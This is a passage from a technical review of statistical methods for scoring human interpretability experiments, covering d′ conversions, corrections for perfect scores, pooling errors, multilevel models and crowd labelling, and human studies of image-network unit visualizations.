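| 0.5 | 63.8% | 39.3% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 82.3% | 71.1% |

With more than two options, no simple formula converts a percentage into d′, so researchers look it up in a table or have a computer search for it. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, calculated values for 2 to 1,000 options after finding that the standard table from 1964 was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. In their table, a score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 0.36 with two options, 1.15 with four and 1.64 with eight. A score of 60% therefore shows much less understanding in a study with two options than in one with eight.

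Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, repeated the calculation and got almost exactly the same values. They also offer an approximation that is easy to reverse:

d′ ≈ a + b × z(P)

For four options, a is 0.839 and b is 1.255. For eight, they are 1.346 and 1.182. A score of 60% with four options gives 0.839 + 1.255 × 0.253 = 1.16, against 1.15 in the table. The approximation can be off by about 0.05 for scores near chance or above 95%. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function that computes exact values from only the proportion correct and the number of options.

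A more familiar way to allow for the number of options is to subtract lucky guesses:

share known = (P − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

By this formula, a reader who gets 60% correct with four options knew 47% of the answers. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* explains that the correction for guessing comes from a different theory, the high threshold model. In that model, a reader either recognises the answer or has no idea and guesses. The model doesn't allow for partial knowledge, such as a feeling that two of the four descriptions are more likely than the others.

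The choice of theory affects comparisons between studies. If signal detection theory is right, the same reader, with a d′ of 1, would appear to know 52% of the answers with two options, 40% with four and 30% with eight. Ratings can help decide between the theories because, as Landy notes, threshold models predict an ROC made of straight lines, whereas normal distributions predict a smooth curve.

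### Perfect scores

Small differences between high percentages correspond to large differences in d′. With four options, going from 50% to 51% correct adds about 0.03 to d′, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.36. At 100%, the formulas give no finite d′. The normal curve extends infinitely in both directions, so no finite point has all of the curve's area to its left, and z(1) is infinite. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate of 0 gives z(0) = −∞.

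Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, argues that a perfect hit rate is usually an accident of a short test. A reader who accepts 20 matching pairs out of 20 would probably miss some out of 2,000. He compares two ways of getting a finite answer. The log-linear rule adds half a "yes" and half a "no" to each kind of trial:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (matching pairs + 1)

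F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (mismatched pairs + 1)

The alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to compute the rate. Suppose a reader accepts all 20 matching pairs and 2 of 20 mismatched ones. The log-linear rule gives H = 20.5/21 = 0.976 and F = 2.5/21 = 0.119, for a d′ of 3.16. The 1/(2N) rule gives H = 0.975 and leaves F at 0.10, for a d′ of 3.24.

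Hautus tested both rules on simulated observers whose true d′ he knew, running 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of settings. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′. Its average estimate was always too low, whereas the 1/(2N) rule's average could be too low or too high. Neither rule worked well for extremely lenient observers. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56.

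The log-linear rule is meant to be applied to everyone's scores, not only perfect ones. It changes ordinary results little. In Landy's example with 60 trials of each kind, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* used the same formulas but applied them only when a rate was 0 or 1.

No correction can recover the true d′ of someone who makes no mistakes. The log-linear rule gives a d′ of 3.96 for a reader with a perfect record on 20 matching and 20 mismatched pairs, and 5.62 for a reader with a perfect record on 200 of each. The difference comes entirely from the length of the test. If many readers have perfect scores, the researchers need harder distractors. Confidence ratings also help, because readers who get every answer right are rarely certain of all of them. Some researchers pool the answers of several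 readers, but this creates other problems.

Hautus simulated only yes/no trials. In a test with m options, adding half a correct answer and half a wrong one would pull every score towards 50%, which is well above chance when there are four or eight options. Adding one extra trial and counting it as 1/m of a correct answer is a closer equivalent, since it pulls scores towards chance.

### When the assumptions fail

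The yes/no formula assumes that evidence from matching and mismatched pairs varies by the same amount. Suppose instead that some descriptions are excellent and others nearly useless, so that the evidence from matching pairs has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the evidence from mismatched pairs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The d′ that researchers calculate then depends on how strict the reader is:

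| Criterion (distance above the mean for mismatched pairs) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The same doubt applies to the comparison of Ana and Ben. Their results fit a single ROC curve if the evidence from mismatched pairs varies about twice as much as the evidence from matching pairs, which could happen if the test mixed easy distractors with hard ones. In that case, Ben is no better than Ana at telling the pairs apart and is just more willing to call a pair a match.

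Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers can't reveal whether the assumption holds, but ratings can. Researchers plot z(H) against z(F) at each criterion and draw the best straight line through the points. The slope of the line is the standard deviation for mismatched pairs divided by the standard deviation for matching pairs. Ana's ratings give a slope of about 1.07, so equal variance is a reasonable assumption for her. If the slope is far from 1, researchers can calculate the area from the line itself:

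AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

They can also report d_a, a related measure that doesn't assume equal variances and equals d′ when the variances are equal. *Visual processing* reported it in a study of what people consciously see. Two-option trials avoid the problem more simply, because the proportion correct equals the AUC whatever the shape of the curves. With the unequal curves in the table above, a reader would get 81% of two-option trials right.

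For tests with several options, Hacker and Ratcliff's formula also assumes that the distractors are "identical and independent". Each one must be equally hard to reject, and mistaking one for the answer must not make the reader more likely to mistake another. Similar distractors break this assumption. If the three distractors in a four-option trial are almost copies of one another, a reader who rejects one rejects them all, so the trial becomes a choice between two options. A reader with a d′ of 1 then gets about 76% right instead of 55%, and the four-option formula converts that 76% to a d′ of 1.72.

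The same error occurs when one distractor is hard and two are easy. If readers always reject the football match and the house prices but often confuse the correct description with another hospital story, they too are choosing between two options. Researchers can avoid this error by using one kind of distractor in each trial and calculating a separate d′ for each kind.

A distractor may also differ from the correct option in only a single claim. The reader's judgment of the claims they share then adds equally to the evidence for both options and cancels out, so the difference in evidence varies less than the √2 formula assumes. If the evidence for the two options has a correlation of 0.5, a reader with a d′ of 1 gets 84% right instead of 76%, and the formula overestimates d′ as 1.41. But a nearly correct distractor also produces far more evidence than an unrelated one, which brings the mean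 evidence for the two options closer together and makes the choice harder. Both effects occur in a real test, and the percentage correct alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A d′ is therefore specific to the distractors as well as the descriptions, and the table for different numbers of options makes two studies comparable only if their distractors were about equally hard.

The formulas for multiple-choice trials also assume that readers don't favour a position. Such a preference lowers accuracy even when the options are shuffled. Suppose a reader gets 90% right when the correct description is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The overall score of 75% gives a d′ of 0.95. Treating "left" as "yes" separates the preference from the sensitivity. The hit rate is then 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40, so d′ is (1.282 + 0.253)/√2 = 1.09. Landy notes that people in two-option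 experiments often have such a preference. For larger numbers of options, *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (2014) describes statistical methods that estimate bias and sensitivity together.

### When a percentage is enough

Many comparisons don't need d′. If the same readers choose among four options for two systems' descriptions, with distractors of the same kind in shuffled positions, the system with the higher percentage correct also has the higher d′, because converting the scores doesn't change their order. The percentage also requires fewer assumptions and is easier to understand. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend scoring such tests by the proportion of correct answers. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Green similarly considered both the percentage correct and the area under the ROC curve objective measures of sensitivity.

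Converting percent correct to d′ is useful when tests have different numbers of options, or when researchers want to compare multiple-choice results with yes/no results. It can also change the relative size of differences. With four options, an improvement from 50% to 60% adds 0.31 to d′, while an improvement from 85% to 95% adds 0.78. A claim that one change to a system helped readers more than another may therefore depend on whether the improvement is measured in percent correct or d′.

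Percentage correct can mislead even within a single study, mainly in yes/no trials. If longer descriptions make readers more inclined to say "yes", the percentage may fall even though readers understand just as much. For these trials, researchers should publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that others can calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) or try a model with different assumptions.

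## Noise, sample size and differences between readers

Ana's d′ of 1.37 came from 200 answers. If she judged another 200 pairs, she would probably get a slightly different score, even if she understood the descriptions just as well. Researchers need to know how large these chance differences usually are before they conclude that one reader, or one way of producing descriptions, is better than another.

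### The standard error of d′

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over many imagined repeats of the same test. A hit rate H from n₁ matching pairs has a standard error of √(H(1 − H)/n₁), which is 0.04 for Ana's 80% on 100 pairs. But d′ uses z(H), and a small error in H becomes a larger one in z(H). The error is multiplied by the slope of z, which is 1/φ(z(H)), where φ is again the height of the normal curve. At H = 0.80, the height is 0.28 and the slope is about 3.6, so an error of 0.04 in H becomes 0.14 in z(H).

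The false-alarm rate F, from n₂ mismatched pairs, works the same way. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ φ(z(F))²)

For Ana this gives 0.0204 + 0.0174 = 0.0378, and the square root, 0.19, is her standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.99 to 1.75. Ben's standard error is larger, at 0.25, because his hit rate of 95% is on a steeper part of z. The difference between their scores is 0.40, with a standard error of √(0.0378 + 0.0604) = 0.31, so it could easily be due to chance.

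Gourevitch and Galanter published this approximation in 1967. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, checked it by computing the probability of every possible combination of hits and false alarms. He found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate for scores up to about 2.5, provided there are at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind. For higher scores, the formula can understate the variance by about 10% even in fairly long tests. High scores are also noisier. With 128 trials of each kind, Miller's exact standard error is 0.16 when the true d′ is 0.5 and 0.26 when it is 3.

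Short tests also bias the average d′. With eight trials of each kind and the 1/(2N) rule for perfect scores, no reader can score above 3.1, so readers with a true d′ of 3 average only 2.64. With 32 trials of each kind, they average 3.14. Leaving out readers whose d′ is undefined, instead of correcting their scores, lowers the eight-trial average further, to 2.06, because it removes some of the best performances.

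Comparing tests of different lengths can therefore show a difference where none exists. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which every participant had a true d′ of 2.56, but half the participants did 20 trials of each kind and half did 80. The group with the shorter test scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Researchers who compare two description methods should use the same number of trials for both.

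### How many trials and how many readers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method of writing descriptions raises d′ by 0.3 for readers who score about as well as Ana. They test at the usual 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference of 0.3 then has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), so the standard error can't exceed 0.107. With n pairs of each kind for each method, the variance of the difference is about 2 × 3.78/n, so n has to be about 660. That makes 1,320 answers per method and 2,640 in all.

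With half as many pairs, an observed difference of 0.3 would just reach significance, but the researchers would miss a true difference of 0.3 about half the time. The number of trials needed rises with the square of the precision, so they would need nearly 24,000 answers to detect a difference of 0.1.

One reader is unlikely to judge thousands of pairs carefully, so researchers divide the work, which means differences between readers also matter. Researchers calculate a d′ for each reader, and the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of these scores divided by the square root of the number of readers. Miller notes that they don't usually have to add the error in each reader's d′ separately, because the standard deviation already includes it.

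A study needs far fewer readers if each one tries both methods. Suppose readers' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the benefit of the new method varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.3, and everyone judges 50 pairs of each kind for each method they see. If every reader tries both methods, about 23 readers are enough to detect an average benefit of 0.3. If each method has a separate group, each group needs about 58 readers. Even unlimited trials would only reduce this to 45 per group, because longer tests don't reduce the differences between readers. When each reader tries both methods, half should start with the new one so that practice doesn't favour either method.

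### Why pooling the answers misleads

A tempting shortcut is to add everyone's answers together and calculate one d′ from the totals. Here are two readers who understand the descriptions equally well, one lenient and one strict, with 100 pairs of each kind:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| Strict reader | 50.0% | 6.7% | 1.50 |
| Both together | 71.7% | 28.3% | 1.15 |

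The pooled d′ of 1.15 matches neither reader's d′. Pooling treats the two readers as one person whose criterion shifts between trials, which has the same effect on the score as noise in the evidence. If readers' criteria follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the pooled score is d′/√(1 + s²). For s = 0.75, a d′ of 1.5 shrinks to 1.2.

Pooling also lowers the score when readers differ in sensitivity. Two unbiased readers with d′ values of 0.5 and 2.5 average 1.5, but their pooled answers give 1.33. Pooling can raise the score if readers see different proportions of matching and mismatched pairs. If the lenient reader above had judged 80 matching and 20 mismatched pairs, and the strict reader 20 and 80, the pooled d′ would be 2.04.

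This complicates comparisons between methods. If one method's descriptions are vague about how much they claim, readers might set their own standards, and its pooled d′ would be lower than another method's even if each reader could separate the pairs equally well with both. Researchers should at least publish the average and the spread of the readers' hit and false-alarm rates. Botella and Suero (2019) showed how to estimate the variance of d′ from these figures when a paper doesn't report it, allowing for readers who differ in sensitivity and criterion. In their simulations the procedure had some bias, but it gave an accurate average d′ when they combined many studies.

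### A model with readers and items

Averaging a separate d′ for each reader avoids the pooling error, but it brings back the bias of short tests if each reader answers only a few questions. A multilevel probit model handles both problems by estimating d′ for all the readers together. It is called "probit" because it uses the normal curve to turn a score into a probability, and "multilevel" because it groups the answers by reader and by item (an activation or a unit, along with its description).

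Let x be +½ for a matching pair and −½ for a mismatched one. For a single reader, the formulas for d′ and the criterion c are equivalent to

z(probability of "yes") = −c + d′x

The multilevel version lets both quantities vary with the reader r and the item i:

z(probability of "yes") = −(c + c_r + c_i) + (d′ + d_r + d_i)x

Here c and d′ are averages for the whole study. A strict reader has a positive c_r, and an unusually perceptive one has a positive d_r. An item whose description sounds plausible beside almost any text has a negative c_i, and an item whose description is easy to tell from the alternatives has a positive d_i. In the model, each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution around zero, and fitting the model estimates its width. To compare two methods, researchers add a term for the change in d′ when the description comes from the new method.

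A reader who gets eight out of eight right no longer has an infinite score. The model combines those few answers with its estimates for readers in general, which puts this reader somewhat above average. After 200 answers, the reader's own results affect the score much more.

The d′ from this multilevel model isn't quite the same quantity as the d′ from the simple formula. The model separates variation between items from the noise, which tends to make d′ larger, for the same reason that pooling makes it smaller. A multilevel d′ is therefore comparable only with others from a similar model, unless researchers convert it first.

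Items need their own terms in the statistical model because researchers want to know how well a system describes activations in general, and the 20 activations in an experiment are only a sample. If the true d′ varies between activations with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 20 of them has a standard error of 0.8/√20 = 0.18, however many people read each description. If two methods describe different sets of 20 activations, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.25. An improvement of 0.3 would then be barely larger than its standard error, and researchers would need about 110 activations per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

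An analysis that ignores this counts 500 answers about one lucky description as 500 separate pieces of evidence. The same caution applies to the figure of 660 pairs above, which assumes that each answer concerns a new item. Having both methods describe the same activations helps, because an activation that is difficult for both lowers both scores by a similar amount.

### Labelling by unreliable crowds

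Many studies recruit readers online and pay them a few cents per task, so some of the answers are careless. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026), a revised version of their crowdsourcing study, describes how to score unit descriptions reliably using such raters.

Raters who see only a unit's strongest inputs measure recall, the percentage of inputs activating the unit that fit the description. They don't measure precision, the percentage of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. If a collection has 2,000 images of animals, and a unit activates only for the 100 that show lizards, the description "animal" has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

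The researchers used the correlation between the unit's activation, a, and the presence of the concept, c (1 if the image contains it and 0 if not):

ρ = average over all images of [(a − mean of a) / SD of a] × [(c − mean of c) / SD of c]

For the lizard unit, "lizard" has a correlation of 1 and "animal" only 0.20. But the formula requires a label for every image, so scoring one description of one unit costs $600 with 50,000 images, three raters per image and $0.004 per rating.

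A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no lizards. An image affects the correlation most when its product in the formula is far from zero, whether positive or negative, so the ideal sample favours images in proportion to the size of that product. The researchers know the activations but not the labels, so they guess the labels with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. They draw 80% of the sample according to these guesses and 20% with equal chances for all images. To correct for the unequal chances, they weight each image by its equal-chance probability divided by its actual probability. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under equal chances therefore counts for a tenth as much. This method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

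The remaining problem is rater error, which was 23% for individual raters on units with known labels. At that rate, the perfect description "lizard" would score 0.13 instead of 1 with a single rater per image, and 0.21 with a majority vote of three. The 2025 version by Oikarinen and colleagues had a lower error rate of 13%, but that figure comes from only five units, all with especially clear concepts.

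Instead of counting votes, the researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that the concept is really there:

P(present | answers) = π P(answers | present) / [π P(answers | present) + (1 − π) P(answers | absent)]

The prior, π, is the probability before anyone has answered. It can be 0.05 for every image, since most concepts are rare, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for the particular image. If raters make independent errors at a rate of 23%, two "yes" answers and one "no" have a probability of 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.136 when the concept is present and 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.041 when it is absent. The results for three raters are:

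| "Yes" answers | Majority vote | Probability if π = 0.05 | Probability if π = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 | present | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 | absent | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 | absent | 0.00 | 0.19 |

When a concept is rare, two votes out of three aren't enough to make its presence likely. The drawback of using SigLIP's estimate, shown in the last column, is that a confident estimate can override two of the three people, so the result is no longer a purely human judgement.

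The Bayesian method reduced the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together with the sampling, it cut the study's cost by a factor of about 40, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 version claimed a factor of 150, so the saving depends heavily on how noisy the raters are and on the units of measurement.

The money paid for 1,000 combinations of a unit and a description: 100 random units from each of two image networks, described by five methods. Three raters judged each of 180 images per combination. These are the average correlations across the two networks:

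| Method | How it finds a description | π = 0.05 | π from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the unit's whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Uses a model that matches images with text | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model summarise the strongest inputs | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | Searches the labels that come with the images | 0.081 | 0.132 |
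| MAIA | Has a language model run its own experiments on the unit | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations ranked first either way, which the researchers attribute to its being the only method fitted to weak activations as well as strong ones. They suggest that the methods based on language models did worse because they focus on the inputs that produce the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because their descriptions vary more in quality.

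The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The method learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP also helped to choose the images and, in the last column, to judge them. When every image had the same prior, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network. The order of the other three methods also depends on the prior. Linear Explanations still came first when the priors came from SigLIP 2 instead of SigLIP, but SigLIP 2 is SigLIP's successor and the two models are closely related.

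These scores can't be used in place of d′. A correlation of 0.2 measures how closely a description follows a unit's activations, and it depends on how common the concept is. If the raters made errors equally often on images with and without the concept, their hit rate would be 0.77 and their false-alarm rate 0.23, giving a d′ of 1.48. But that d′ would measure how well people spot a named concept in an image, which they can do perfectly even when the description of the unit is wrong.

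### Excluding readers

The raters in *Beyond Top Activations* were selected for having more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, but their agreement on the ten test units was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the paper's authors reached 0.77 on the same units. Some disagreement came from unclear descriptions, including one that read "Undetermined Selectivity".

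Careless answers lower d′, especially for good readers. Someone with a true d′ of 3 who answers at random on 10% of yes/no trials will score about 2.45, and someone with a true d′ of 1 will score about 0.89. Excluding careless readers avoids this, but the exclusion rule may also select readers by their scores.

Excluding readers for low scores on the main trials inflates measured sensitivity. If 100 people guess at random on 20 two-option questions, about 25 of them will get 12 or more right. If a researcher discards the rest as inattentive, the remaining readers average 64% correct, which converts to a d′ of 0.52 even though their true d′ is 0.

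Screening readers with separate practice trials prevents this error but can still inflate the result if the practice requires the skill being tested. For example, half the readers might have a d′ of 2 while the other half can't use the descriptions at all. If researchers keep only those who get at least four of six two-option practice questions right, they keep 99% of the first half and 34% of the second. The average d′ then rises from 1.0 to about 1.5, and the average score on the main trials rises from 71% to 81%.

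A better check tests attention without requiring people to understand the descriptions, such as an instruction in the middle of a question to choose the last option. Researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any scores, report how many people they excluded under each method, and publish the results with and without those people. If one method's descriptions are so confusing that more of its readers give up and fail the checks, excluding those readers makes that method look better than it is.

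## Experiments that describe units with pictures

The largest identification experiments with people used image networks, where a description can consist entirely of pictures. In a typical trial, nine images on one side of the screen activate a unit strongly, and nine on the other side activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear between them, and the reader picks the one that activates the unit more. The papers report percentages of correct choices, which are converted to d′ here using the two-option formula. These d′ values are probably a little low because the percentages pool many people and units.

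### Photographs and synthetic images

Researchers find photographs that strongly activate a unit by running a large collection through the network and keeping the ones with the strongest responses. They can also generate an image with a program that starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's response, with extra rules that keep the result from looking like static. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit, whereas photographs contain many things that occur together. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, its top photographs will show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky.

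Borowski and colleagues compared photographs and synthetic images on Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In their first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs (d′ 1.99) and 82% with synthetic images (d′ 1.29). When they were right, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 91% of trials with photographs (d′ 1.90) and 72% with synthetic images (d′ 0.82).

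The second experiment also varied how many pictures people saw. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image (d′ 0.87 and 0.51). Extra pictures therefore helped more when they were photographs, probably because people could compare the photographs and ignore whatever the photographs didn't have in common. People who had worked with image networks did no better than people who hadn't. It also made little difference whether the units came from a published selection of especially interpretable units or were chosen at random.

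The test images were photographs too, which might have favoured photographs as descriptions. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on real images. That is a fair answer, but synthetic images might still be better at isolating the cause of a response.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. In one copy the square was where it reduced the response most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Readers saw nine reference images, all of the strongly activating kind, and chose the copy that would still activate the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, not to its whole face,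 should know which square matters. The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the trials themselves:

| Reference images | Online participants | d′ (converted) | Two of the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 0.62 | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 0.62 | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 0.62 | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 0.58 | 70% |
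| None | 60% | 0.36 | 62% |

Synthetic images gave no advantage. People scored 60% without any description of the unit. They could guess that covering the main object would matter most, and always choosing the copy with the main object least covered gets 63%. The pictures therefore added about seven points to what people could guess from the photograph. Over half of the d′ of 0.62 was available without the pictures, so it does not measure only how well people understood them.

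The later study's task was much harder, so the drop from 92% to 67% does not show that the earlier participants had understood nothing. Participants in the later study had to tell apart two copies of one photograph rather than two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range, and their accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the copies. Unlike the earlier participants, they also got no feedback after the practice trials.

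### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Image networks have become much larger since Inception V1, and there were reasons to expect their units to become easier to interpret. A larger network has more units to divide among the patterns it represents, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. Of the more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

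Scores with photographs were around 80% for every network (d′ about 1.19). None of the newer networks scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (ViT), scored slightly lower. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so the study can't rule out smaller effects of network size or training data. Scores were again higher with photographs than with synthetic images, even for a network trained to resist tiny deliberate distortions, although earlier work had suggested that such training would make synthetic images clearer.

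The figure of 80% applies only to the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with the same reference images but less extreme test photographs. They first used photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which still activate it more than 99% of images do. ImageNet, the collection they used, has about 1.28 million training images, so roughly 12,800 activate the unit even more strongly. With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at this step and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic references, people were close to chance on the less extreme photographs. Units that scored high on the easy version didn't reliably score high on the harder ones.

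The harder trials may be unfair. If a unit responds strongly to one pattern and moderately to another, pictures of the first can't help anyone recognise the second. The researchers checked for this by plotting the responses, and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly instead of separate clusters. This is weak evidence against the problem, because one pattern can shade into another without leaving a gap. For example, the strongest responses of Bricken and colleagues' unit for Arabic script were mostly to Arabic, and its weakest were mostly to other text. So accuracy may fall because the pictures describe little beyond the top of the unit's range, rather than because people misread them.

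Even this study covered only a tiny share of the units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so others could build automated measures that predict people's scores.

### Neurons and learned directions

People may also fail because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This happens in superposition, when a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by spreading each pattern over several of them.

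Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions in three experiments with 481 participants. They used two older image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and a simpler method than an SAE, called non-negative matrix factorization. It arranges the activations for many images as the rows of a table A and looks for two smaller tables such that

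A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z lists how much of every direction one image contains. No entry in either table can be negative. For each of 80 neurons in each network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then picked the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. One group of readers saw pictures for the neurons, and another saw pictures for the matching directions:

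| Experiment | Network | Neurons | d′ (converted) | Learned directions | d′ (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 1.13 | 83.5% | 1.38 |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 1.01 | 85.1% | 1.47 |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 1.05 | 81.5% | 1.27 |

Directions scored higher than neurons each time, and each difference was statistically significant. The network's decisions depended on the directions at least as much as on the neurons, so the higher scores did not come from choosing directions that don't matter to the network. Scores for directions rose with depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after a correction for multiple tests. In the study of nine networks, which used neurons and channels, scores rose clearly with depth only in the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images.

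The choice of unit also changes comparisons between networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally readable when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead when judged by directions. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, as one would expect if superposition were hiding its patterns from anyone who looked at neurons one by one. The flat result across nine networks might therefore partly reflect the choice of units. Two networks are too few to be sure, and the researchers learned each set of directions from the images that most activated one neuron, not from the layer's activity as a whole.

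### Solving trials by elimination

In these trials, readers can use the weakly activating images to choose by elimination. If those images all show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs, a reader can choose the other photograph. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said afterwards that the weakly activating images played an important part in their decisions.

The usual way of choosing images lets people answer correctly without identifying what a unit responds to. For a unit that responds to fish scales, the images at one end of its range will show fish and those at the other end might show dogs. A person can get every trial right by matching the animals, without thinking of scales.

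In Experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues tried to prevent participants from relying on sorting images by category. For each set of strongly activating images, they looked for weakly activating ones in the same categories, so that if one set showed fish, the other would too. If there were too few, they moved up to a broader category, up to four times. If sorting by category had produced much of the score in Experiment I, scores should have been well below that in Experiment II. The score for neurons fell by 2.6 points, and the score for directions rose by 1.6. But the two experiments had different participants, and after looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly worked.

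In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured the shortcut more directly. They kept the trial from the study of nine networks but replaced the strongly activating images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Readers who relied on understanding those images should have dropped to 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 in 2,480 trials (d′ 0.36), and 46 people scored 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 in 1,840 trials (d′ 0.13).

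The 95% confidence intervals are 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32. They are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if every answer were independent. This hardly matters for ResNet-50, but it makes the result for ViT-B/32 less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests.

Colin and colleagues conclude that scores for different networks aren't comparable, because elimination works better on some than on others. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the controls, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, which would reverse the ranking. But this depends on how one allows for elimination:

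| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original percentage correct | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the control | 23 | 26 |
| Share of the possible improvement on the control | 58% | 57% |
| d′ from the strongly activating images, if the two sets give independent evidence | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Comparing gains in points doesn't account for the fact that ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain, while ViT-B/32 had 46. The third row divides each gain by that margin, and the two networks tie. The last row uses signal detection theory. If a reader gets independent evidence from the two sets and combines it optimally, the squares of the two d′ values add, so the strongly activating images contribute √(d′² − control d′²). On that assumption, ResNet-50 stays ahead. The control shows that a three-point difference is too small to rank these networks, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

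The results still support the claim that people learn something from the pictures, even after accounting for the elimination shortcut. Elimination alone gave 60% accuracy on ResNet-50, and people needed the strongly activating images to reach 83%. If the two sources of evidence are independent, removing the shortcut lowers d′ only from 1.35 to 1.30. Subtracting one d′ from the other instead gives 0.99, which is still far from zero.

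Some of the older comparisons hold up better than others. Photographs may have beaten synthetic images partly because weakly activating photographs are easier to rule out than weakly activating synthetic images. However, photographs also did better when people saw only one strongly activating image and so could not use elimination. Elimination was also impossible in the experiment with covered squares, which had no weakly activating references. The result most at risk is that nine networks of very different sizes are about equally readable. Controls have been measured for only two of the nine, and they differ by more than six points, which is more than the gap between those two networks' scores. Real differences between networks could therefore be hidden, in either direction.

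### Locating and naming

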